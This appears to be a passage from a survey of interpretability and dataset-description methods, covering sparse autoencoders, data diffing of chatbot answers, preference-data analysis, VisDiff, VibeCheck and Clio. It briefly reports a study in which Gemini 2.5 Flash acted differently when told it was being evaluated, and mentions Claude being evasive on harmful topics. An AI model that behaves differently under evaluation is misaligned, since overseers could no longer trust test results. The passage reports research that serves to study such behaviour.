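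The measures by Klotz and colleagues distinguished trained SAEs from an untrained one, which several older measures did not do reliably. However, the researchers randomized only the SAE, not the image model. Passing that test therefore shows that training the SAE made a difference, but not how much of the result comes from what the image model had learned.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such findings with a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs because the analysis had tested many points without correcting for how many would look significant by chance.

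Searching a dictionary carries the same risk. Suppose someone checks 16,000 features for any that fire more often in one group of texts than in another, and accepts results that would occur by chance 5% of the time. Even if the groups don't differ, about 800 features will pass. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of features tested, which lowers it to about 3 in a million, would remove nearly all of these.

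Méloux and colleagues argue that this correction isn't enough for neural networks. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights and trained a simple classifier to predict from its activations whether each review was positive. The classifier did better than chance even though the network had learned nothing, presumably because different words still produced different activations.

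Their remedy is to repeat every analysis on the same network with random weights, and to count a finding only if the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. When they applied this to classifiers like the one above, some findings disappeared and others weakened considerably. They call this test a very low bar, because a finding can pass it and still be one of several incompatible explanations that fit the data equally well, like the different dictionaries an SAE learns from different seeds. The researchers want explanations to come with a measure of uncertainty, and to be tested by how well they predict what happens when someone changes the network or its input.

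### Labelling without a dictionary

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) ask whether training a dictionary is necessary. They regard an SAE as a lossy compressed copy of its training data. Their alternative, HARP, keeps the original activations in a searchable database, each with the text around its token. The database held 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, compared with roughly a billion for the Gemma Scope dictionaries they tested it against.

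To describe an activation, HARP gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) a few tools and has it work through a loop:

1. Search the database for the most similar activations and read their texts.
2. Guess what the texts have in common.
3. Average the activations that fit the guess, which gives a direction u of length 1.
4. Remove that direction from the activation and search again.

The removal in the last step is

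a′ = a − (a · u) u

where a is the activation. With the two neurons from the earlier example, take an activation of (5, 2). The search first returns texts about law, which give u = (1, 0). Since a · u = 5, removing this direction leaves (0, 2), and the next search returns texts about cooking. The language model accepts a topic only if it disappears from the search results after this step. It never sees the text that produced the activation, so it can't simply summarize it.

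Balasubramanian and Feizi tested HARP on Gemma 2 9B with 200 summaries of bills from the US Congress and 200 short passages from Wikipedia. They averaged each text's activations over all its tokens and asked for the five main topics. They compared HARP with the largest public SAE for that model and with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. They used GPT-5 mini to rate how much of each text's content the five topics covered. HARP's coverage was 1.6 to 1.9 times as high as that of the other two methods. The SAE's descriptions were often vaguer.

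The comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers adapted HARP after seeing its results but left the SAE as it was. HARP at first did poorly on the bills because its database contained few legal texts, so they added some that did not overlap with the test. They present this as an advantage of HARP, since an SAE would need retraining to cover a new subject.

HARP returns its search history and the direction for each topic, so a reader can check the steps that led to a label. But it describes each activation separately, in whatever words the language model generates. An SAE gives every input a strength for each feature in the same set, so researchers can compare how often a feature fires in different datasets.

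## Comparing and searching datasets by learned feature

An SAE uses the same features for every text, so researchers can use it to label a dataset. After one pass through the SAE, each of a million chatbot answers has thousands of yes-or-no labels that researchers can count, compare and search. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used such labels to study language models through their training data and outputs. They call this approach *data-centric interpretability* and presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

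### From a document to a list of strengths

Every document first goes through a *reader model*, here Llama 3.3 70B, no matter who or what wrote it. The company Goodfire had already trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on this model's activations for chatbot conversations. The dictionary gives each feature a strength on each token, and the document's value for a feature is the highest of these:

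vᵢ = max(strength of feature i on token 1, on token 2, …)

The resulting list of 65,536 numbers is the document's *SAE embedding*. Most of these numbers (about 61,500) have a label, such as "mentions of dogs", unlike the numbers in an ordinary embedding.

Taking the maximum preserves brief cues. If a feature fires at a strength of 7 on one token of a 1,000-token answer and nowhere else, the maximum is 7, while the average is 0.007. But one stray firing can count as much as a theme that runs through the whole text. Longer texts also have more chances to activate a feature, so a comparison between a terse model and a wordy one will probably show some differences caused only by length.

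### Finding what differs between datasets

With yes-or-no labels, data diffing is mostly subtraction. Suppose a feature fires in 620 of 1,000 answers from model A, 150 from model B and 300 from model C. To find what is special about A, Jiang and colleagues subtract the highest share among the others, which gives 62 − 30 = 32 percentage points. They then turn the raw differences into readable findings:

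1. Take the 200 features with the largest differences and write new labels for them from examples in the data.
2. Have a language model merge the labels into at most ten hypotheses, such as "this response presents information as a table".
3. Have a language-model judge decide, for every answer, whether the hypothesis applies.
4. Report the difference between the judge's counts, which no longer depends on the SAE.

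The first tests used film descriptions sorted by genre and chatbot answers rewritten in different tones, so the true differences were known. GPT-5 scored how well the top five SAE features matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The features averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. Asking GPT-5 directly for the main difference between the two sets of texts scored 0.90 and 0.78, so the SAE had no clear advantage on these easy cases.

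Some of the lower scores may understate the SAE's performance. For the "organized" tone, one of the top features concerned transitions in question-and-answer material and was scored as only related. But the instruction for that tone asked for answers formatted as a list of frequently asked questions, so the feature described the change more precisely than the label "organized" did.

The researchers next compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. The largest difference was an open offer of further help, which appeared 46.3 percentage points more often in Grok-4's answers than in those of GPT-5, the next highest. Grok-4 also asked for additional context far more often. One riddle described eggs going in and out of a carton, then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that no basket had been mentioned, answered several readings of the question, and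 invited the user to clarify.

A method that used only language models found much the same trait. It had a model list the differences between answers to the same prompt, then clustered the lists. It reported that an open-ended invitation was 46.1 points more common in Grok-4's answers. The finding that Grok-4 has this habit is therefore well supported, but it is weak evidence that an SAE is needed to detect the habit.

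The SAE did better on average than the language-model methods. Its hypotheses described larger differences, and more of them passed the judge's check when many models were involved. It also picked up small details. For example, it found that GPT-OSS-120B's answers contained garbled special characters 35.4 points more often than any other model's, which neither language-model method listed. The characters could come from a fault in how the answers were stored rather than from the model itself, but an analyst would want to know about them either way.

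The table shows how many tokens, in millions, each method processed.

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, differences summarized | Language model, differences clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| One model against the model it came from | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One model with and without an added instruction | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The saving is largest in the first row because the reader model processes each answer only once, however many comparisons follow, while the language-model methods must process the answers again for each comparison. The token count is only a rough guide to price because it excludes dictionary training and the price per token varies between models.

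In the experiment behind the last row, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash either that it was being evaluated or that it was running in production, then gave it programming problems. When told it was being evaluated, the model restated the aim of the problem 23.4 points more often than with no instruction. But the production message also led to more explicit planning and step-by-step explanation, so the model may have been reacting more to being given an instruction than to the idea of a test.

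Jiang and colleagues also compared OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, looking for features that became more frequent with each of five releases. Answers increasingly mentioned trade-offs and criticisms, and from GPT-4.1 onwards they often ended with an offer of tailored follow-up. The researchers also looked for features of prompts and answers that became more closely associated over time. The results suggested that newer models tend to describe objects as if they were alive when a user asks them to play a character. To check this, the researchers wrote 185 new role-play prompts with GPT-4o's help. The behavior became more common with each model, and GPT-5 showed it almost every time.

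### Properties that unexpectedly occur together

The same labels can show which properties tend to appear in the same document. If P(i) is the share of documents with feature i, and P(i, j) is the share with both i and j, the *normalized pointwise mutual information* of the pair is

NPMI(i, j) = log( P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ) / (−log P(i, j))

The numerator compares how often the two features occur together with how often they would by chance. Dividing by −log P(i, j) scales the result to range from −1 for features that never occur together, through 0 for unrelated features, to 1 for features that always occur together.

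Suppose two features each appear in 10 of 10,000 documents, and appear together in 8. If they were independent, they would appear together in 0.01 documents on average, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 0.0008 / (0.001 × 0.001) = 800. The natural logarithm of 800 is 6.68, and dividing it by −log 0.0008, which is 7.13, gives a score of 0.94. Two common features that each appear in 5,000 documents, and together in 4,000, score only 0.51.

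This sensitivity to rare pairs is useful for finding unusual parts of a dataset, but it also means that two features get a perfect score of 1 if each fires in only one document and it is the same document. The researchers therefore left out very rare features, along with very common ones.

A dictionary of 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion pairs, and most of the strongest correlations are obvious, like "dog" with "pet". Jiang and colleagues kept pairs with high normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) whose labels had dissimilar meanings. They also had a language model discard labels about grammar or formatting. A person still has to read the documents behind the remaining pairs, since two features sometimes coincide only because the same word activates both.

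To test the method, the researchers hid ten generated texts at a time among 990 ordinary ones. Some were Croatian texts full of emojis, some explained baseball rules in slang, and others gave conservative views on economics in academic prose. The SAE recovered all of these combinations. A language model given the whole collection and asked to list surprising correlations found them only some of the time, and its answer changed with the order of the texts. With five Croatian texts in every 1,000, for example, it identified the emojis in two of ten batches.

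In real internet comments, features for offensive language appeared together with features for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, a large collection of training text, software appeared with a question-and-answer format, and biography with category labels. These pairs point to Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, both known sources of the Pile. The language model's own list for the Pile also included programming topics in question-and-answer format, so finding that pair did not require an SAE either.

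The best result came from the data used to train Tulu-3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B. In a sample of 10,000 prompts and responses, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt correlated with features for "hope" in the response. The responses contained the sentence "I hope it is correct" because of a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data. The language-model baseline did not find this correlation.

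The researchers then checked whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit. They wrote new problems, varying whether each had several parts and whether it involved a character, as in "Anna has six apples". Tulu-3 produced the sentence, especially for problems with several parts and a character, and those two properties also triggered it on some programming questions. The ordinary instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B never produced it. As with the baseball on the whale, the researchers used an overview to make a prediction and then confirmed it on the model. They made this prediction from the training data alone.

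### Grouping texts along a chosen axis

Ordinary embeddings mostly group texts by subject, which is unhelpful for comparing tone or style. With an SAE embedding, a user can type a phrase, keep only the features whose labels resemble it, and cluster the texts by those features. The similarity between two texts is the Jaccard similarity of their active features.

Jiang and colleagues tried this on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by whether the problem was about money, time and distance, or counting objects. An embedding model instructed to group them by style of reasoning did the same. Using only the 500 SAE features closest to "step by step reasoning" instead separated the solutions into those that proceed by "first" and "then", those that argue with "so" and "since", and those that go straight to the calculation.

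As a test of how clear the groups were, a language model assigned each solution to a group using only the group descriptions. It agreed with the SAE's grouping for 75%, 55% and 73% of the solutions in the three groups, and with the grouping from ordinary embeddings for 42%, 94% and 98%. Guessing would get a third right, so the styles of reasoning here are real but blurry categories.

The method failed on Twitter posts labeled for sentiment or emotion. None of the combinations of phrases and numbers of features that the researchers tried produced groups that matched the labels, and ordinary embeddings didn't either.

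One likely reason is that the similarity measure counts every feature equally. Suppose a dictionary has separate features for grief, loneliness, regret and disappointment but only one for surprise. A post that activates "grief" and "loneliness" has a similarity of 0 to one that activates "regret" and "disappointment", the same as its similarity to a post that activates only "surprise". Clustering would then separate kinds of sadness before it separated sadness from surprise. SAE training does nothing to make the number of shared features a good measure of similarity.

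### Searching for a property

Most search systems look for texts *about* something. A researcher who studies chatbots may instead want answers that *have* a property, such as hedging or flattery. To search by SAE, Jiang and colleagues find the features whose labels best match the query, optionally let a language model sort them by relevance, and give each document a score:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

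where the v's are the document's strengths for the chosen features, and the weights are larger for more relevant ones.

For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text that discussed a model losing track of its context, while the SAE returned a text that repeated the French words "de la peur" over and over.

The researchers built a benchmark from six datasets of 10,000 texts, each with 30 to 50 queries, and used a language model to decide which texts were relevant. They measured success by *average precision*. At each relevant text in the ranking, they calculated the share of texts up to and including that one that were relevant, then averaged these shares. If the only two relevant texts rank first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

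The strongest competing method used a language model to write phrases that a matching text might contain, then searched for those phrases with OpenAI's embeddings. The table shows the average over all queries, with the same settings for every dataset.

| Dataset | Embeddings with invented phrases | SAE | Both rankings combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
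| Reasoning traces | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| The Pile | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Short stories | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Scores for single queries varied much more than these averages suggest. For prompts that mix languages, the SAE scored 0.81 and the embeddings 0.24. For prompts that ask for a story, the SAE scored 0.11 and the embeddings 0.72. Users can't easily tell in advance which method will work better for their query, which is a good reason to combine the two.

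### The influence of the reader model

Like the maps based on CLIP, these labels reflect the model that processed the data, in this case Llama 3.3. When a Llama feature for cautious language activates on an answer from GPT-5, it does not show that GPT-5 has such a feature, or why GPT-5 wrote the answer. This matters less for data diffing than for claims about how GPT-5 works, because data diffing is about what the texts contain, and a judge can check the result.

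The reader model's dictionary also limits what a search can find. Jiang and colleagues repeated the hidden-text experiment with a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. Using a dictionary of about 16,000 features, the search recovered none of the planted combinations, and none of the dictionary's feature labels mentioned Croatian or Slavic languages. Using a dictionary of about 65,000 features for the same model, it recovered some of the combinations, among many false leads.

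Labels are another weak point. In Goodfire's dictionary, 537 features share the label "Offensive request from the user", while one labelled as about black holes fires only on the word "black". Labels for a larger reader model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, predicted its features' behaviour on GPT-5's answers better than labels for an 8-billion-parameter version did, but were not clearly better on biology abstracts or the Pile. Writing new labels from the texts being studied improved search on similar texts, and the researchers relabelled features this way before comparing models.

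### Features that predict an outcome

Often a researcher has an outcome to explain as well as a pile of texts. A news site knows how many clicks each headline received, for instance, and wants to know what the successful ones had in common. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced a method for this called HypotheSAEs, which has three steps:

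1. Train an SAE on the embeddings of the texts.
2. Select the features that best predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model compare texts on which a selected feature fires strongly with texts on which it doesn't fire, and write down the difference.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being surprised or shocked get more clicks". The second step can use LASSO, a penalized linear regression like the one behind datamodels. If three features all respond to protests, the penalty tends to keep one and set the coefficients of the others to zero, leaving a short list with few repeats.

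Unlike the method of Jiang and colleagues, HypotheSAEs starts from embeddings of whole texts rather than single tokens, and it can learn its dictionary from the dataset under study. A dictionary for news headlines had features for protests, how-to questions and cats. A dictionary for US Congress speeches had features for the national debt, postal reform and complaints that Congress was doing nothing.

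On artificial datasets with known answers, HypotheSAEs recovered the right hypotheses with an F1 score at least 0.06 higher than other methods. On real data, its hypotheses predicted the outcome better. In *Position*, a later paper from the same group, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) add that more of its hypotheses were statistically significant and that human raters found them more helpful. They also report that HypotheSAEs beat a version that skipped the SAE and selected numbers directly from the embeddings.

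Other researchers have since adapted the idea. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) accounts for background variables in the second step, which can reveal patterns that cancel out in the full dataset. For example, if questions in headlines attract readers to sports stories but put them off political ones, a single regression over both may show no effect. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a visual tool that relates features to a text classifier's predictions and errors. This use of SAEs is close to slice discovery.

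*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses features to find signs of AI-written text, and reports that these signs make strong classifiers. It is worth checking what the signs are, because in an earlier study, a feature that separated human from AI writing fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. That may reflect how someone prepared the dataset more than how AI writes.

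### Testing thousands of features at once

Comparing two datasets on 65,000 features carries the same risk of chance findings as the dead-salmon experiment. Even if the datasets did not differ, about 3,250 features would pass the usual 5% threshold. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests lowers it to about 8 in 10 million, which also hides modest real differences.

Researchers can get around this with *held-out data*, by picking promising features on one part of the data and testing only those on the rest. Suppose each dataset has 3,000 documents, and a feature fires in 10% of one and 14% of the other. Chance would produce a gap that large about twice in a million tries, slightly too often to pass the threshold for 65,000 tests. Now suppose the researcher uses half of each dataset to choose 20 features, including this one, and tests those 20 on the other half. The threshold is now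 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. In the remaining 1,500 documents from each dataset, the probability of the same gap arising by chance is about 0.0008, so the feature passes despite the smaller sample.

The comparison of chatbots was less strict. Jiang and colleagues counted a difference as valid if the judge's labels differed by more than 1 percentage point, and the judge used the same answers that had suggested the hypothesis. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 2 points more than a third of the time for a trait that appears in half of 1,000 answers from each of two models. Grok-4's 46-point lead is far larger than that, but the 1.2-point difference in sarcastic agreement listed for Gemini 2.5 Pro is much less certain.

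The trends across OpenAI's models need similar caution. Five frequencies in random order have a 1 in 120 chance of rising at every step, so about 550 of 65,536 features would do so by chance. The researchers looked at the features with the largest overall increase, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The role-play finding is the most convincing because they tested it on new prompts.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that any system for generating many hypotheses should come with a method for testing many at once. Another option is to start with fewer features.

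### What people reward in chatbots

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to produce answers like the ones people chose. People rarely say why they chose an answer, so it is hard to know what a model learns from this data. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) applied the HypotheSAEs approach to seven preference datasets.

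Their SAE works on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers, so its features describe ways in which answers differ. Each dataset gets its own dictionary of just 32 features, of which about four are active for a given pair. A person can read all 32 labels in a few minutes. The researchers kept only labels that predicted a feature's behaviour on held-out pairs, after correcting for the number of tests. They then fitted

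P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the feature's strength, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. Including ℓ keeps a general taste for long answers from showing up as a taste for something else. If α and ℓ are zero and β is 0.4, a pair in which z is one standard deviation above average has σ(0.4), or a 60% chance, of A winning.

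The table gives some of the effects as changes in how often an answer wins, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by visitors to a public website) | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness) | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
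| PRISM (conversations about values) | won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment (also about values) | stresses sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit (votes on replies) | uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Some datasets contain conflicting preferences. HH-RLHF rewards answers that refuse unethical requests, while LMArena's strongest preference is against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. Developers who mix such datasets may be training a model on contradictory signals.

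The features also show what a dataset can't measure, since votes can reveal what people think about a value only if some pair of answers differs on it. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instructions, but PRISM used 21 models, whose answers differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with diverse values, so its features are more about content.

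These few features predicted preferences fairly well, improving on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a specially trained neural network did. In a dataset where people had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, while 33% matched at least one of four inactive features. So high a match rate for inactive features suggests that many features are broad or that the judge was lenient.

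The effects are correlations, so people may have been responding to something else that accompanies a feature. But when the researchers relabelled the LMArena examples in which votes against refusals had favoured harmful answers, safety on the RewardBench 2 benchmark improved by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

### The dispute over whether SAEs are useful

While these applications were appearing, SAEs did poorly in other tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. According to Peng and colleagues, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations, even when examples were scarce or labels noisy. In a second study, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected concepts better than an SAE. Prompting and further training were also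 better than SAEs at making a model include a chosen concept in its answers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cited such results when it gave SAE research a lower priority in 2025.

Peng and colleagues accept these findings but argue that they concern only *known* concepts. To detect basketball players, for example, someone can collect examples and train a classifier. An SAE can only lose information here, since it rebuilds the activations imperfectly. But someone who wants to know what makes headlines popular doesn't yet know which concepts to look for, and an SAE supplies thousands of candidates.

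On this view, errors also matter less in discovery than in detection. A feature that fires on only half of the headlines about protests would be a poor detector, but it can still lead a researcher to suspect that protests matter. The researcher can then test that idea by labeling every headline directly, without the SAE, and discard it if it is wrong.

The argument is persuasive about false suggestions, which a later check can reject, but less so about missing ones. The small Gemma dictionary had no feature for Croatian, so it produced no hypothesis to check. Language-model methods also found Grok-4's habit, so discovery has other tools. Peng and Movva helped invent HypotheSAEs, so they have a stake in the argument.

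The distinction between known and unknown concepts also doesn't fit all the evidence. In property search, the user names the concept, yet SAEs did about as well as strong competing methods, and better on some datasets. The concept-detection tests gave every method labelled examples to learn from, whereas a search provides only a phrase. The availability of labelled examples may therefore matter as much as whether anyone has thought of the concept before. The two groups of researchers also overlap, since Neel Nanda co-wrote both *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and the paper by Jiang and colleagues.

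Peng and colleagues acknowledge a more basic objection, that the most important problems may involve known concepts. A developer who needs to stop a model from flattering its users already knows what to look for, and the simpler methods have a better record at that task.

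## Descriptions of datasets written by language models

To compare chatbots, Jiang and colleagues used an SAE to find possible differences and language models to phrase them and count how often each one held. Other methods use only language models. Pasting a dataset into a prompt and asking for a summary rarely works, because most datasets are too long and a reader couldn't tell whether the summary was true. Many of these methods therefore separate writing a description from checking it.

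### Proposing differences and checking them

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, introduced a way to describe how two collections of texts differ. It has three steps:

1. Show GPT-3 five texts from each collection and have it complete a sentence that begins "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Repeat this with other texts until there are 60 candidate descriptions, such as "is more positive".
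2. Give a second model, UnifiedQA, one text from each collection and ask whether the description fits the first text better than the second. Then swap the texts and ask again.
3. Do this for 400 random pairs, and return the five descriptions that best tell the collections apart.

A pair scores 1 if UnifiedQA picks the text from the expected collection both times, 0 if it picks the other text both times, and 0.5 if it picks each text once. A description unrelated to the difference between the collections averages about 0.5.

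The researchers tried this on 54 classification tasks for which people had already described what the texts in one class had in common. They counted a success if any of the five descriptions meant the same or nearly the same as the human one. A small version of GPT-3 succeeded on 7% of the tasks without the checking step and on 31% with it. Training GPT-3 on examples of the description task raised this to 61%, and using a larger version raised it to 76%.

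Some of the descriptions were better than the human ones. Several research groups had used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries, which is where the sentences came from. In a dataset of spam text messages, it reported that the spam contained more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues then trained a classifier on that dataset and tested it on ten of their own work messages that contained links. It labelled all ten as spam, but none once the links were removed.

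A difference can be real and still be of no interest to the user. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore added the user's goal to the prompt, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They also used a simpler score, for which a judge reads one text at a time:

V = (share of texts in A with the property) − (share of texts in B with the property)

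Suppose a judge reads 100 reviews of a budget airline and 100 of its parent company. If 24 of the budget airline's reviews and 8 of the parent company's mention a lack of legroom, V is 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16. A judge can also answer with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1, and V is then the difference between the two averages.

To test the method, the researchers generated 300 pairs of text collections with a known difference. Each pair also had a more obvious difference that was irrelevant to the goal. For example, the correct answer might be that one collection contained more texts about sports, while the more obvious difference was that it was in English and the other was in French. The table shows how often GPT-4's description matched the correct answer.

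| | With the goal | Without the goal |
|---|---|---|
| With checking | 27% | 15% |
| Without checking | 8% | 5% |

When GPT-4 knew the goal, the success rate more than tripled with checking, but nearly three-quarters of the answers were still wrong. The test was hard because it included an obvious decoy, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

### Comparing sets of images

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang et al., 2023) applied the same scheme to images. Its system, VisDiff, takes 20 random images from each set and captions each one with a model. GPT-4 then proposes ten differences based on the captions, and the system repeats this three times with new images. It then uses CLIP to measure how well each proposal fits every image in both sets, and ranks the proposals by how well these scores separate the sets.

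The main test used 150 pairs of image sets with known differences. An easy pair might show dogs in a park and cats in a park, a medium pair SUVs and sedans, and a hard pair men wearing Rolex watches and men wearing Omega watches. GPT-4 graded the answers, giving 1 for a match and 0.5 for a partial match.

| Difficulty | Average score, first answer | Average score, best of five answers |
|---|---|---|
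| Easy | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Hard | 0.61 | 0.80 |

GPT-4 graded proposals that it had written itself, which could have inflated these scores, but on a sample of 200 proposals its grades had a correlation of 0.80 with human annotators' grades. VisDiff also worked fairly well when the two sets were partly mixed. Swapping 30% of the images between the sets in each hard pair lowered the score for the first answer from 0.63 to 0.49.

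VisDiff's best-known finding concerns ImageNetV2, a dataset that researchers built to mirror ImageNet. Models trained on ImageNet do 11–14% worse on ImageNetV2, and the reason had been unclear. VisDiff's top description of ImageNetV2 was "photos taken from Instagram". The description is plausible because some of the dataset's photos date from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing quickly, while those in ImageNet are older. But Dunlap and colleagues did not show that these photos caused the drop.

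VisDiff also compared images that two ResNet classifiers got wrong with images they got right, and its top descriptions of the misclassified images involved people or objects made to look human. As a test, an object detector sorted ImageNet pictures by whether they contained a person. The classifiers were about 3 percentage points less accurate on pictures with people, so the description was right but explained only a small part of the errors.

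A later system, *ImageSet2Text* (2025), describes each set in more detail before the language model proposes differences. On the same 150 pairs, it tied with VisDiff on the easy pairs when only the best of five answers counted, and it scored higher on every other measure.

### Comparing the style of chatbots

Two chatbots can give equally correct answers in very different styles. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to read pairs of answers to the same prompts and propose traits on which they differ, such as "formal" versus "friendly". Two cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, then judge which answer in each pair has more of the trait. Because language models often favour whichever answer comes first, each judge sees every pair in both orders, and its verdict counts as a tie if it changes with the order.

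They scored each trait by

separability = (pairs in which A has more of the trait − pairs in which B has more) / all pairs

If the judges find chatbot A friendlier in 50 of 100 pairs, chatbot B friendlier in 20 and neither in 30, the separability is 0.3. VibeCheck drops traits with a separability near zero and traits on which the two judges rarely agree. It then uses the remaining traits to predict which chatbot wrote each answer, and has GPT-4o look for new traits in the pairs where the prediction was wrong.

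The researchers used VibeCheck on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Llama 3 70B was unexpectedly popular there, since it scored lower than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on standard tests. According to VibeCheck, Llama was funnier than those models, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics. The traits VibeCheck found identified the chatbot in 80% of pairs, compared with 72% for a fixed list of ten common traits. Both sets of traits predicted votes about 61% of the time, so the discovered traits were no better at explaining why people preferred one chatbot.

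Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's results with an earlier study in which 200 people read answers by ChatGPT and by humans. VibeCheck found most of the differences those readers noticed. It missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts and that its answers kept to the literal question while human answers digressed. The researchers attribute these misses to the proposer, which was also a GPT model. If the proposer doesn't detect invented facts, it can't list them as a difference, even with more pairs to read.

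### Clio

Clio, a system developed by Anthropic, summarizes one large collection instead of comparing two, and a language model reads every item in it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, designed it to show how people use Claude without anyone having to read their conversations. It has five steps:

1. *Extraction.* A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers a question about it in a sentence or so, such as what task the user wanted done.
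2. *Embedding.* Another model turns each answer into an embedding.
3. *Clustering.* The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into groups, often thousands of them.
4. *Naming.* A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short summary.
5. *Hierarchy.* Claude sorts the groups under broader titles, and those under broader ones still. In one example, 100,000 conversations form 1,000 groups, which fit under 100 middle titles and ten top ones.

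The reader can start with the ten top titles and open any of them, or explore a map of the groups coloured by language, growth or another property. The question in the first step determines what the groups represent. If that question is about the user's prompting style instead of the task, the same conversations will form different groups.

Broad titles lose a lot of detail. In the researchers' examples from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, one person asked about concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real", and another asked how to use less graphics memory when training a language model. The lowest-level titles describe both requests well, but the top-level title for both is "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

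Four measures protect users' privacy. The model leaves out private details when it summarizes a conversation, and again when it names a group. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes any group whose summary still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained private information, compared with 1.5% of their summaries and none of the group summaries. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical chats and found that layered checks like these, including the model that audits the summaries, can miss major leaks.

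Privacy restrictions also prevent most analysts from opening the conversations behind a group, so they can't check whether its title is right. Only a small number of authorized staff can open them, for example to investigate abuse.

### How accurate Clio is and what it found

To test Clio on data with known topics, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations, spread evenly over 20 topics and 15 languages. Clio formed and named its own groups, then assigned each group to one of the 20 topics. This put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. Accuracy was 84% on a second set, which covered harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs. The researchers suggest it was lower partly because Claude was evasive about these subjects when writing and summarizing the conversations.

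The test was fairly easy for two reasons. Each topic had nearly 1,000 conversations, so none was rare, and Clio received the list of topics for the last step. When Clio wrote its own top-level titles instead, most were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics ended up under a title about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

The first large study covered a million conversations on Claude.ai. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at over 10%. Smaller categories included interpreting dreams and running tabletop role-playing games. Conversations about ageing populations and care for the elderly were more common in languages other than English.

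Clio also revealed abuse that single conversations would not have shown. One group contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the requests broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. The researchers also looked for groups of conversations that Anthropic's safety filters often flagged but Claude rated as harmless. One was about combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons.

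These results describe what people ask Claude for and are weak evidence of what Claude knows. If few people ask about medieval law, Clio will have no group for it, even if Claude could answer every question about it. A large group may also cover something Claude does badly. The same method gives very different results for different populations of users. In WildChat, for instance, many people wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while another public collection contained many attempts to test a chatbot's limits.

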